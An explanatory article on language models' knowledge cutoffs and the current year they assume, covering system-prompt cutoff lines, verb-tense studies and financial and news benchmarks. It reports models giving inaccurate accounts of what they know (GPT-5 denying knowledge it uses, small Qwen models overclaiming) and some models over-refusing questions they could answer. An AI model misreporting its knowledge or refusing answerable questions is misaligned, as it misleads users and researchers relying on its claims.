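Stating a cutoff that is too early causes needless doubt. If its prompt gives May 2025 as the cutoff, Opus 4.6 should neither confirm nor deny a user's claim about an event in July 2025, even if its training data contained hundreds of reports of that event. A user without web search then has to check the claim elsewhere, although the model may have been able to answer correctly.

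A simple calculation shows how a developer could weigh the two costs. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the model is right about an event in a given month, *D* is the cost of a confident wrong answer, and *N* is the cost of needless doubt about something the model knew. Treating the month as known costs (1 − *p*) × *D* on average, and treating it as unknown costs *p* × *N*. The developer should therefore treat the month as known only if

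*p* > *D* / (*D* + *N*).

If a confident wrong answer is four times as bad as needless doubt, the model has to be right more than 80% of the time to justify answering confidently. If the two were equally bad, 50% would be enough. A developer who worries mostly about false denials will therefore state a cutoff some months before the data ends.

Web search favours an earlier cutoff, because needless doubt then does little harm beyond the time and price of a lookup. If that halves *N* in the example, the threshold rises from 80% to about 89%. Without search, needless doubt does more harm, so a later cutoff becomes more attractive. Anthropic's published prompts are for chats without search, so the early cutoff in Opus 4.6's prompt is a cautious choice.

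The calculation also treats every subject alike. A model may have learned a lot about a national election from its last month of data but almost nothing about changes to a small software library, so a single date in the prompt has to be a compromise.

### Shorter lines from Meta and OpenAI

Meta's prompt for Llama 3.1 gives the knowledge cutoff and the current date but no instruction about later events, so the model must have learned in post-training how to use the two dates. This keeps the prompt short, but it doesn't show whether Meta wants the model to hedge, refuse or give its latest information.

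OpenAI's wording is harder to study because the company hides its instructions to models in the API. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, dmarkin complains that GPT-5.4 gives its cutoff as June 2024 and will not "state reliably" facts from after that date. When dmarkin asked the model whether its system prompt mentioned a cutoff, it said yes and gave the same month.

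Another participant got the same result and cited OpenAI's documentation, which gives GPT-5.4's cutoff as August 31, 2025, 14 months after the June 2024 date. The version dmarkin tested has March 5, 2026 in its name. On that day, a model relying on the June 2024 line would calculate that its knowledge was about 21 months old, when the documented figure was about six months. It would also place the November 2024 US election after its cutoff.

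The model's answers don't prove that the line exists, because models often give the wrong cutoff when asked. A model could have learned the wrong month in training and repeated it every time. A line in the prompt is more likely, though, because the model wrote the cutoff as "2024-06", which looks more like prompt text than ordinary conversation, and attributed the date to its system prompt. The participant who reproduced the problem also thought OpenAI's own system prompt might be influencing the answer.

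If the line does exist, it was probably a mistake. A cautious developer might state a cutoff a few months too early, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, but 14 months is a lot to leave out. Another participant reported getting news up to June 2025 from GPT-5.4 without web search, so the model seems to know about events long after the supposed cutoff. OpenAI may have copied the line from an older model's prompt and not updated it. Another participant similarly suspected that system prompts aren't necessarily tied to a particular model's cutoff.

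The participant who reproduced the problem promised to raise it with "the team", but nobody in the thread reported a cause or a fix. Developers can't edit OpenAI's hidden instructions, but they can state the August 2025 cutoff in their own system message. If the hidden line is there, the model then receives two different cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 responded in opposite ways to an instruction to use a different date, so developers would have to test which cutoff GPT-5.4 follows.

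## Which year models assume, and how far a supplied date changes it

When the prompt contains no date, a model has to assume one if its answer depends on it. Asking the model what year it is gives one date. Its verb tenses give another, because people write "in 2019 there were" about the past and "in 2040 there will be" about the future, and a model learns to do the same. In August 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University measured both years in open models and then tried to change them.

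### The year in a model's verbs

The researchers gave each model the words "In 1950 there", then "In 1951 there", and so on, and recorded how probable each possible next word was. They counted "was" and "were" as past tense and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. The associative current year is the first year *y* for which

*p*ᵧ(past) < *p*ᵧ(present or future).

The present and future tenses are grouped together because English often uses the present tense for scheduled events, as in "in 2028 there is an election". The table shows the calculation for an invented model.

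| Year in the prompt | was | were | is | are | will | Past | Present or future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30% | 55% | 2% | 4% | 1% | 85% | 7% |
| 2022 | 26% | 44% | 6% | 11% | 5% | 70% | 22% |
| 2023 | 20% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 13% | 50% | 42% |
| 2024 | 8% | 12% | 14% | 20% | 38% | 20% | 72% |
| 2025 | 4% | 6% | 11% | 15% | 58% | 10% | 84% |

The past tense still leads in 2023, by 50% to 42%, but trails in 2024, so this model's associative year is 2024. Moving five points from past to present or future in the 2023 row would change the answer to 2023, so a small difference in probabilities can cause an error of one year. The rows total less than 100% because other words can follow "there", but in the real models the five verbs took over 90% of the probability on average.

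The measure works because the tense people use for a year depends on when they are writing. Text about 2021 uses "will" if it was written in 2019 and "were" if it was written in 2023. If a model's training data ends in December 2023, all of it was written before 2024, so the verbs after "In 2024 there" are nearly all present or future.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried six other openings, such as one about a magic show, and 12 sentences in which the verb comes before the year ("The mood was celebratory in…"). The change from past to present appeared near the end of the training data each time, so it does not depend on one phrase.

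### How close the verbs come to the cutoff

Across 13 base models, which have only been pre-trained, the associative year differed from the year of the stated cutoff by 0.85 years on average. The older method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.71 years. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, to find the month whose version of Wikipedia the model predicts best.

The comparison is a little unfair to the older method. Cheng and colleagues designed it to detect old copies of Wikipedia, so it should often give a date well before the cutoff. For the five models with data to September 2020, it was off by only six months. Nearly all of its error comes from the other eight, whose data ends in 2023.

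The 13 models also have only two cutoff years between them, 2020 and 2023. Someone who answered "2023" every time would be wrong by three years for five models and right for eight, an average error of

(5 × 3) / 13 = 1.15 years.

The associative year's 0.85 is not far below that. The associative year also separates the two groups completely, which is better evidence for it. It was 2019 or 2020 for every model with the earlier cutoff and between 2021 and 2024 for every model with the later one. It was too early for eight models, exact for four and too late for one. A sensible guess at the present would add a year or two to the cutoff, but there is no sign of that in the verbs.

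A version of the test that adds a month to the prompt missed by 0.75 years on average. Over half of that error came from the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, for which the test gave January 2029. The other 12 models missed by less than five months on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the test gave April 2023, eight months before the stated cutoff but only a month after the date Pęzik and colleagues estimated from news questions. This one agreement may be luck, though the two methods have almost nothing in common.

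OLMo 2's developers publish its training data, so the researchers could check where the associative year comes from. Pre-training ran in two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. The researchers counted which verbs followed "In [year] there" in a sample of each stage. These counts alone would put the associative year at 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. At the switch between stages, the 7-billion-weight model's associative year moved from 2022 to 2024, and the 1-billion-weight model's moved from 2021 to 2023. Both then barely changed, even during post-training.

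### The year a model names

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked. To measure it, Van Adrichem and colleagues took a model's most probable answer to each of ten prompts, averaged the answers, and rounded to a whole year. Some prompts were direct questions, while others asked which weekday Valentine's Day falls on this year or requested a story that opens with the current year. They gave base models unfinished sentences such as "Today, the year is" instead.

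At the end of pre-training, OLMo 2 did not consistently assume one year. The 7-billion-weight model's assumed year averaged 2016, and the 1-billion-weight model's averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. On average, neither model gave its most likely year a probability much above 6%.

After supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example conversations, both models answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60% for the smaller model and 52.5% for the larger. Later steps of post-training changed little. Some of the improvement may come from the prompts, which were unfinished sentences before fine-tuning and instructions after it.

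To find out what in the example conversations taught the model its year, the researchers fine-tuned the 1-billion-weight model again on altered data. In one version they deleted every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. This model named 2021 in all nine prompts where it gave a year, with an average probability of 19%. A control model fine-tuned on the unaltered data named 2023, at 47.5%. Learning to answer instructions was therefore enough to produce one consistent year, but the years in the examples helped determine which one.

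In eight other versions, the researchers shifted every number from about 1000 to 9999 up or down by a fixed amount, which changed prices and distances as well as years. Subtracting 35 turned 2023, the most common year in the examples, into 1988, and the model trained on those examples then gave 1988 as the current year. Seven of the eight models gave exactly the shifted year and the other was off by one year, even when the target was 2223. This happened despite pre-training on text that runs to December 2023, so a developer who reuses old example conversations could make a new model assume an old year without noticing.

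### What a supplied year changes

To test the effect of a year in the system prompt, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of the 1-billion-weight model with "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt. They then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250 and measured both current years each time.

The model gave exactly the supplied year for 94.6% of the targets, with an average error of 0.45 years. The line giving the year always contained 2023 during training, yet the model learned to read the year from it. The control model, trained without such a line, was exactly right for 50.7% of the targets.

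The associative year matched the target for only six of 351 target years (1.7%), and Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that prompting barely changes it. Their results also allow a milder reading, because the associative year always fell between 2019 and 2030 in these tests. It could therefore match only 12 of the targets, and it matched six of them. A model whose verbs always implied the same year would have matched one.

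The supplied year seems to have affected the verbs when it was close to the training data. With 2029 in the prompt, the associative year was 2029, but with 2041 it was 2024 and with 2223 it was 2023. A real date line is usually within a few years of the cutoff, so most of the 351 targets are much harder than those a deployed assistant would be given. Six matches are too few to say how reliable the effect is within a few years of the cutoff. The tests also used whole years, so they cannot show what happens when a date line is only a few months past the cutoff.

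Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the prompting test, without extra training, on OLMo 2 7B and nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The table gives the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly. The table's figures for OLMo 2 1B differ from those above by one or two target years because the paper gives slightly different numbers in two places.

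| Model | Named the supplied year | Verbs matched the supplied year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, no year line in training | 51.3% | 1.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B, year line in training | 94.0% | 2.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
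| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

In ten of the 12 rows, the supplied year changed the model's answer more often than it changed the model's verb tenses. For Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B, it changed the tenses more often. Qwen 3.5 27B's verbs matched 187 target years, most of which must lie decades from the present, so a prompt can make some models use tenses that fit a distant year. Model size does not explain the pattern. Gemma 3's verbs followed the prompt less often as the models grew from 4 to 27 billion weights, while Qwen's 4B and 9B models did far worse on verbs than both the 2B and the 27B.

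The low scores for naming the year look worse than they probably are. The score depends on the average of ten answers, and a single stray answer can spoil it. When the supplied year was 2041, the control version of OLMo 2 1B scored 2039. Nine answers of 2041 and one of 2023 would give

(9 × 2041 + 2023) / 10 = 2039.2,

which rounds to 2039. Its errors for 1988 and 2005 fit one stray 2023 as well. Gemma 3 27B's 29.6% may therefore mean that the model usually gave the supplied year but slipped on one or two of the ten prompts, perhaps those that asked for a story. The published scores don't settle this, and a user who asks a direct question might have much better luck.

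### Why training and editing did not move both years

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to change the year OLMo 2 1B assumes by changing its weights. They fine-tuned it on shifted years, as described above, and tried weight editing, which directly changes a small part of the weights to replace something the model has learned. They used one editing method to change the single fact of what year it is, and another to change which tense goes with each of a range of years. The table shows the associative year that each approach produced.

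| Target year | Target in the system prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Editing the tenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

Editing the tenses moved the associative year to within six years of every target, but the models still named 2022 or 2023 when asked. Editing the fact made the declarative year exactly right for all eight targets, but the associative year stayed between 2020 and 2023.

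Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the associative year forward more readily than back. Every target before 2023 left it at 2020, while three of the four later targets moved it most or all of the way. One plausible reason is that pre-training data contains far more text about what happened in 1990 or 2010 than about 2045, so fine-tuning has less to overwrite when it moves the year forward. The paper describes the associative year as falling back to about 2020 for targets beyond 2041, but its own result for 2058 is 2050.

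A model whose associative year closely matches the intended year can still use the wrong tense for other years. The researchers also compared each model's verbs with the correct tense for every year from 1900 to 2250, using a penalty that rises as the model gives the correct tense a lower probability. The model fine-tuned for 2041 had a penalty of 1.24. The model with 2041 in its prompt had a lower penalty, 0.81, even though its associative year was still 2024.

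They explain the split by proposing that the two years depend on different parts of the model's computation. For the verbs, they used pairs of prompts in OLMo 2 7B, such as one about 1960 and one about 2040. While the model processed the first prompt, they replaced one small component of its intermediate results with the same component from the second, and the verb changed tense to match. This worked at the last token of the year, in layers from about the 4th to the 22nd. Replacing a randomly chosen component instead gave the expected tense in only 14% of pairs, the share in which the tense should not have changed anyway.

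To study the declarative year, they switched off parts of the model, five layers at a time at a single token, and measured how much the answer changed. The layers and tokens that mattered most were different for "What is the current year?", "Current year:" and prompts asking for today's date. Often the first token mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time.

The evidence for a distinct mechanism is good for the verbs but weaker for the named year, because the fairly blunt tool that found no common location could have missed one. The successful edit of the single fact also suggests there may be one, because a change in one layer altered the answers to differently worded prompts, though in the smaller model. The editing experiments changed one thing at a time, so they show that neither edit carries over to the other year, but not whether a developer could apply both edits to the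 same model and get a consistent result.

### Other ways to look for the assumed year

Verb tense after three words is a narrow test of what date a model assumes, and other tests give different results. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried two that rely on facts. In one, they replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Paris climate talks, there". The past tense dominated for all 29 events, including ones that had not happened when the training data ended.

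The other test used questions about the latest instance of something that recurs, such as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics. A model that answers Pyeongchang is behaving as though the year is between 2018 and 2021. Base models gave an answer that was correct for 2023 on only 4% of prompts and a once correct but outdated answer on 81%. After post-training, the models declined to answer 54% of the time. *Set the Clock* (2024) compared models' answers with the correct answers for each year and also found that models tended to use older facts than their cutoffs would suggest. Fine-tuning on answers from a chosen year reduced this lag, so training can change how recent a model's facts are as well as the year it names.

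Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, looked for an assumed year without asking about time directly. They asked 12 models to rate how similar two years are, from 0 to 1, for every pair between 1525 and 2524. People distinguish small differences best near a reference point, and if the same applied to models, neighbouring years should seem least alike around the model's present. Five models gave a fairly clear result:

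- GPT-4o: 2024
- Qwen 2.5 72B: 2020
- Qwen 2.5 14B: 2012
- Gemini 2.0 Flash: 2011
- Llama 3.1 70B: 2010

The last of these is hard to reconcile with the verb test, which gave 2022 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues warn that other properties of the numbers affect their estimates. They fixed the reference year at 2025 for the rest of their analysis. The ratings may partly reflect how much text exists about each year.

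### Larger models and a question about today

The tense test needs the probability of each possible next word, which is easiest to get from a model that researchers run themselves. The largest model van Adrichem and colleagues tested has 27 billion weights. Larger commercial models have been tested with factual questions instead. In November 2026 *ViAdminShift* tested whether putting the current date in the system prompt makes a model use its information about Vietnam's 2025 reform. The questions named a ward and its old district and asked for the province. All the models had shown that they could name the new provinces when the question mentioned the reform.

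Reasoning is text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. With reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100% of answers, even though the prompt contained today's date. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 31% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 19%. Starting the question with "as of" and the month and year worked better. For GPT-6, this cut the share of purely outdated answers by 74 percentage points compared with putting the date in the system prompt. When models reasoned first, seven of eight gave no purely outdated answers with the same phrase. A date tool helped much less. Without reasoning or an instruction to use the tool, five of six models never called it.

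These results fit the finding that a date line can change the year a model names without changing everything that depends on the year. But they test something different, because a question about an old district can prompt an answer based on the old map, whatever the date. For three Claude models, adding the Vietnamese word for "currently" to the question worked about as well as adding the date, so those models could apparently answer from the new map once the question was clearly about the present. The comparison also covers only 80 wards and one reform, with mostly single runs, and the researchers designed it after seeing their first results.

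Adding "as of" to every question can also cause errors. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two of the models with knowledge of the reform, began to place wards from unchanged provinces in neighbouring ones, and their accuracy on those wards fell by 18 to 21 points.

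## Stated knowledge cutoffs compared with what models know

Researchers can test a stated cutoff without seeing the training data. They collect facts with known publication dates, ask a model about each one, and calculate its accuracy for each month of publication. Accuracy stays fairly steady for the period that the training data covers well, then falls, and researchers take a point in that decline as the measured cutoff.

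The measured cutoff depends on how the researcher defines it. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly for every month through June, then 65% for July, 50% for August, 35% for September and 25%, the score for pure guessing, from October on. Researchers with the same data could report the cutoff as June, the last month before accuracy declines; July, the last month above the halfway mark of 52.5%; or October, the first month at the guessing level.

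A post-trained model may also refuse to answer questions about events after its stated cutoff even if it learned about them, and a test with open questions counts these refusals as ignorance. Multiple-choice questions force an answer, but the model will guess some of them correctly.

### Different sources, different cutoffs

Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model has a separate "effective cutoff" for each source in its training data. They defined it as the date of the version the model fits best. In their example, a person asks a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, without realising that its knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022.

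"Dated Data" defines a model's effective cutoff as the month whose text the model predicts best, measured by lowest average perplexity. It tests one source that people keep revising and one that they mostly leave alone. The first is about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, saved as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. The second is 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020.

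Three models trained only on the Pile, an open dataset, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text from March 2020, as expected, since the dataset's copy of Wikipedia dates from that month. The Pile's developers had included that copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a version of the Pile without the duplicates, its effective cutoff was earlier, because older pages from web crawls then made up more of the Wikipedia text.

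Models trained on more web pages matched the Wikipedia copies in their training data less well. LLaMA, Meta's first Llama model, was trained on a Wikipedia copy from August 2022 but best fitted a version from between 2017 and 2020, the years of its web crawls. FalconRW's developers excluded every page on Wikipedia's own site from the training data, but the model still best fitted Wikipedia as of about January 2020 because other sites had copied the articles. Software that removes duplicates often misses such copies. FalconRW's data, for example, contained two versions of an article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers.

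The method needs the probability of each token, so it works mainly on open models. It also measures how familiar a text's wording is to the model, which may still be unable to answer questions about the text.

### News questions and partial cutoffs

Researchers can test any model they can access by asking it questions. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft about 8,400 questions about the news, then kept the 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the event. They kept a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024, and rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They told the models being tested to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. The language model that had drafted the questions then scored each answer from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions.

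Their algorithm can find several drops in one model's scores, and it found two for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The model declined to answer 29% of the questions in the first period, 47% in the second and 95% in the third. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 matches the later drop. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pre-trained the model on data to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of newer text.

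Their own results for other models make this explanation less convincing. Twelve of the 35 models they tested, from nine companies, have their first drop between February 12 and February 26, 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all ended their main pre-training data in the same two weeks. The questions may have become harder from that point, or the companies may have used some of the same web data. The questions can't have become impossible, because xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 show no drop until late 2024. Partial cutoffs may well exist, but the February 2023 drop alone is weak evidence of how any one company trained its model.

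The researchers also asked each model for its cutoff. Of the 23 models whose developers state one, 17 gave an earlier date, six gave the same month and none gave a later one. Models may be repeating what they learned about older assistants. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a stated cutoff of September 2021, and many of its replies giving that date are on the web. Eight other models gave 2021 in at least one answer, including Claude 3 Opus, whose training data runs to August 2023.

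A model that states an early cutoff may still answer questions about later events. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, but it declined only 32% of questions about events after its measured cutoff of September 2023. Its average score on those questions was 0.19 out of 2, so most of the answers it gave were wrong. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, declined just 13% of questions about events after its measured cutoff.

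Some models decline to answer too often. *TiEBe* (2025), a test about notable world events, found that Sabiá-3 refused unusually often even on events before its stated cutoff. GPT-4o's scores dropped on October 29, 2023, which fits its stated cutoff of October 2023, but it declined 99% of the questions about later events. The drop may therefore partly reflect where GPT-4o has learned to stop answering.

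### Testing knowledge and claims on the same facts

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested both what models know and what they claim to know. The study concerns backtests, which ask a model to predict something that has already happened, such as last year's inflation, and compare the prediction with the result. A backtest is invalid if the model has already learned the result. To avoid this, researchers use events after the stated cutoff, ask the model what it knows, or tell it to answer as if the date were earlier. The paper's benchmark, FinDendro, tests all three safeguards.

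It contains 2,226 US facts dated from January 1999 to September 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly values of economic series such as unemployment and the oil price, 540 are month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 are monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The researchers scored answers against the figures as first published, so later revisions could not make a correct answer look wrong. Just over half of the facts date from 2021 or later, the period that includes the tested models' cutoffs.

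Each fact produces four prompts. For US inflation in June 2023, which was 3.0%, the possible values are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.

- **Value:** The prompt asks what inflation was in June 2023, and the model picks one of the four values.
- **Recall:** The prompt asks the model to recall the figure from memory. Each value appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess, which makes eight options.
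- **Predict:** The prompt asks the model to predict inflation in June 2023. Each value appears once as an outcome the model already knows and once as a prediction of an unknown outcome.
- **Dated prediction:** This is the same as the previous prompt, except that it begins by telling the model to assume that today is May 31, 2023 and to answer as it would on that date.

The model replies with a single letter, so in the last three prompts that letter gives both its answer and its claim. The researchers shuffled the options and sent each prompt separately.

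### Keeping lucky guesses out of the score

A model can answer many such questions correctly without remembering the answer. Economic figures often barely change from month to month, and picking the value closest to last month's figure gives the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts. Qian and colleagues left those facts out of the knowledge score, which leaves 1,007 numerical facts. They kept the June 2023 question because inflation in May was 4.0% and the closest option, 3.4%, is wrong.

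The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of the months, so a model that always answered "unchanged" would seem well informed. The researchers therefore calculated accuracy separately for months when the rate rose, fell or stayed the same, and averaged the three results. Always answering "unchanged" then scores one third. With all 333 Federal Reserve facts included, the score for guessing is

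(1007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1340 ≈ 0.27.

They calculated the end of each model's knowledge from the value prompt, with the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020 as a baseline. The actual cutoff is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between the baseline and 0.27. For a model with a baseline of 75%, the threshold is

0.27 + (0.75 − 0.27) / 2 = 0.51.

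The model-identified cutoff is the last quarter in which the share of facts that the model claims to know, in its answers to the recall prompt, stays above half its level for 2015 to 2020. If a model claimed to know 40% of the facts from those years, its model-identified cutoff is the last quarter in which it claims to know more than 20%.

### Knowledge that models deny

The table shows how often each model was right on the value prompt and how often it claimed to know the answer on the recall prompt.

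| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims not to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 71% | 31% |

The "Correct" column covers the 1,340 controlled facts and the "Claims to know" column covers all 2,226, so small differences between them mean little. GPT-5's 38-point gap is too large for the different fact sets to explain. The two small Qwen models err in the opposite direction, claiming to know about 70% of the facts while scoring not far above chance.

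GPT-5's 61% is an average over two different periods. Up to its measured cutoff, GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of the controlled facts, yet answered 75% of those correctly. After the cutoff, it denied knowing any of the facts, and its accuracy fell to 33%. Its denials are reliable for recent facts but misleading for older ones. GPT-4o's claims are much more informative, since it was right on 83% of the facts it claimed to know and 34% of the rest.

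The mismatch between what models claim to know and what they get right is largest for exact figures. GPT-5 chose the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. Asked for Intel's closing price in January 2021, it answered that it didn't know but guessed 55.51, which was correct. For Federal Reserve decisions, the models' claims were much closer to their accuracy.

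A denial like this can be true. Someone who can't name a share price may still recognise it in a list of four, and could fairly say "I do not know this value". But that partial knowledge makes a backtest unreliable. If a researcher tested GPT-5 only on facts it claimed not to know, the model would still answer three quarters of those from before its cutoff correctly and would look like an excellent forecaster.

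### Several end dates for one model

The next table compares the dates for the four larger models. For the models that Pęzik and colleagues also tested, the last column shows the drops they found with news questions, though their version of GPT-4o may differ.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Financial claims end | Financial knowledge ends | Drops on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
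| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | Oct 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | Jul 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q3 2024 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Q2 2023 | Q1 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2021 | Feb and Sep 2023 |

GPT-5's stated and measured cutoffs nearly coincide, while those of Llama 3.3 70B are up to two and a half years apart. The largest gap is for financial facts. Llama's accuracy on these falls to chance after mid-2021, but it still claims to know facts from the next seven quarters. Yet it could answer questions about news from well into 2023, probably because a model needs to see an exact figure many times to remember it, and few pages repeat one month's exchange rate, while hundreds report a major news story. The difference fits the idea of Cheng and colleagues that a model's cutoff depends on the source.

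These dates are less precise than they appear in the table. Qian and colleagues ran each prompt once, and about 30 controlled facts fall in each recent quarter, so a two-quarter average is based on about 60 answers. If the true accuracy is 50%, sampling error alone can move that average by up to about 13 points in either direction. When the researchers lowered their thresholds, the estimated cutoffs for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved by at most one quarter. Llama's gap stayed at six or seven quarters, so that result is fairly solid. But for GPT-4o, the gap between the end of its knowledge and the end of its claims grew from one quarter to six, so its dates depend on the method.

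The benchmark also covers only one country and three kinds of figures, so it cannot show when a model's knowledge of politics or medicine ends. A model may get some answers right by extending a trend, because the controls remove only the simplest way of doing so.

### Telling the model that it is an earlier date

With the dated prompt, the share of GPT-5's answers that included a claim to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. The share fell from 63% to zero for Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy stayed at 41%, and from 33% to 4% for GPT-4o, whose accuracy went from 43% to 44%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 37% to 46%, again with almost the same accuracy.

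The drop in claims partly reflects the models following the instruction. Nobody on May 31, 2023 could have known June's inflation, so a model that answers as if that were the date has to choose an option that denies knowledge. The unchanged accuracy matters more because it shows that the instruction didn't stop the models from using what they had learned. On facts from before its measured cutoff, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its dated answers as predictions, and 82% of those answers were correct. On facts from after the cutoff, its accuracy was 39%.

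FinDendro's questions make it easy for a model to use such knowledge, since the right figure is always among the options. A test with more material to reason from gave a less clear result. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for companies' actual quarterly earnings per share. The model was close to the right figure for 87% of results published before its knowledge began to decline and 31% of those published after the decline ended. When it was given financial reports from before each quarter and asked for a forecast, its errors were larger in the later period. But so were those of an older model that knew neither period, and the two increases did not differ significantly. Knowing an outcome therefore doesn't always measurably improve a forecast. Other studies, including *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), also combine false dates with cutoff tests.

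### Models trained only on older text

Leaving later text out of the training data should prevent the problem altogether. Qian and colleagues tested 11 models trained this way from three families, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, with training cutoffs from 2014 to 2022. The models are small, with about 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and often chose the first option whatever the question. Instead of asking each model to choose, the researchers therefore compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

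Accuracy was between 25% and 30% both before and after each model's cutoff. The largest difference was about four points, and all the differences were small enough to be due to chance. These models probably do not know later outcomes, but the test cannot confirm this because they do not seem to know earlier ones either. A useful comparison would need a much larger model with an equally strict cutoff, and training one for every date a researcher might want would be expensive.

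### Newer models that know more than their stated cutoff allows

Llama 3.3's stated cutoff is much later than its measured one, but for some recent models the stated cutoff is earlier than the measured one. Li, Wan and colleagues wrote 9,000 four-option questions about Chinese and US financial information from January 2023 to September 2026, 200 for each month, and asked each one three times. They define the measured cutoff as the first month in which accuracy reaches its final low level. To see how much this date varied, they repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the questions. The table gives the range of the middle 90% of the dates.

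| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

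There is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra has knowledge from after its stated cutoff, because its date barely moved in the resampling. GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge could extend anywhere from one to four months past its stated cutoff. The last month about which these two models showed extra knowledge was May, since June is the first month at the low level.

The exact matches for the Claude models should be read with the same caution. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached its lowest point eight months later, so FinDendro's halfway rule would probably give it an earlier cutoff. Haiku 4.5 scored only 37% in the last month before its cutoff and 27% in the month after, so there was little decline to measure. Its result does fit Anthropic's practice of publishing two dates, because the measured cutoff matches the reliable knowledge cutoff, which is five months before the training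 data ends.

A model's cutoff also differs by subject. For Haiku 5.5 it was March 2026 for market movements, June for industry news and August for economic data and policy. The August date is two months after Anthropic says the training data ends. The model may have been able to answer some of those questions from earlier information, or the estimate may be unreliable so close to the last month of questions.

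### What the cutoff line gives a model

The cutoff line may be a model's main source of information about its own cutoff. The self-reports that Pęzik and colleagues collected are consistent with this. Four of the six models that named exactly the stated month were Llama models, and Llama 3.1's standard prompt contains the month.

A model can repeat its cutoff date without being able to use it to judge individual facts. When Qian and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for its cutoff, it gave December 2023. But it claimed to know particular facts less often when they dated from after the first quarter of 2023, and its accuracy declined for facts from much earlier. A user couldn't tell from any of these three dates whether to trust the model's figure for inflation in June 2022.

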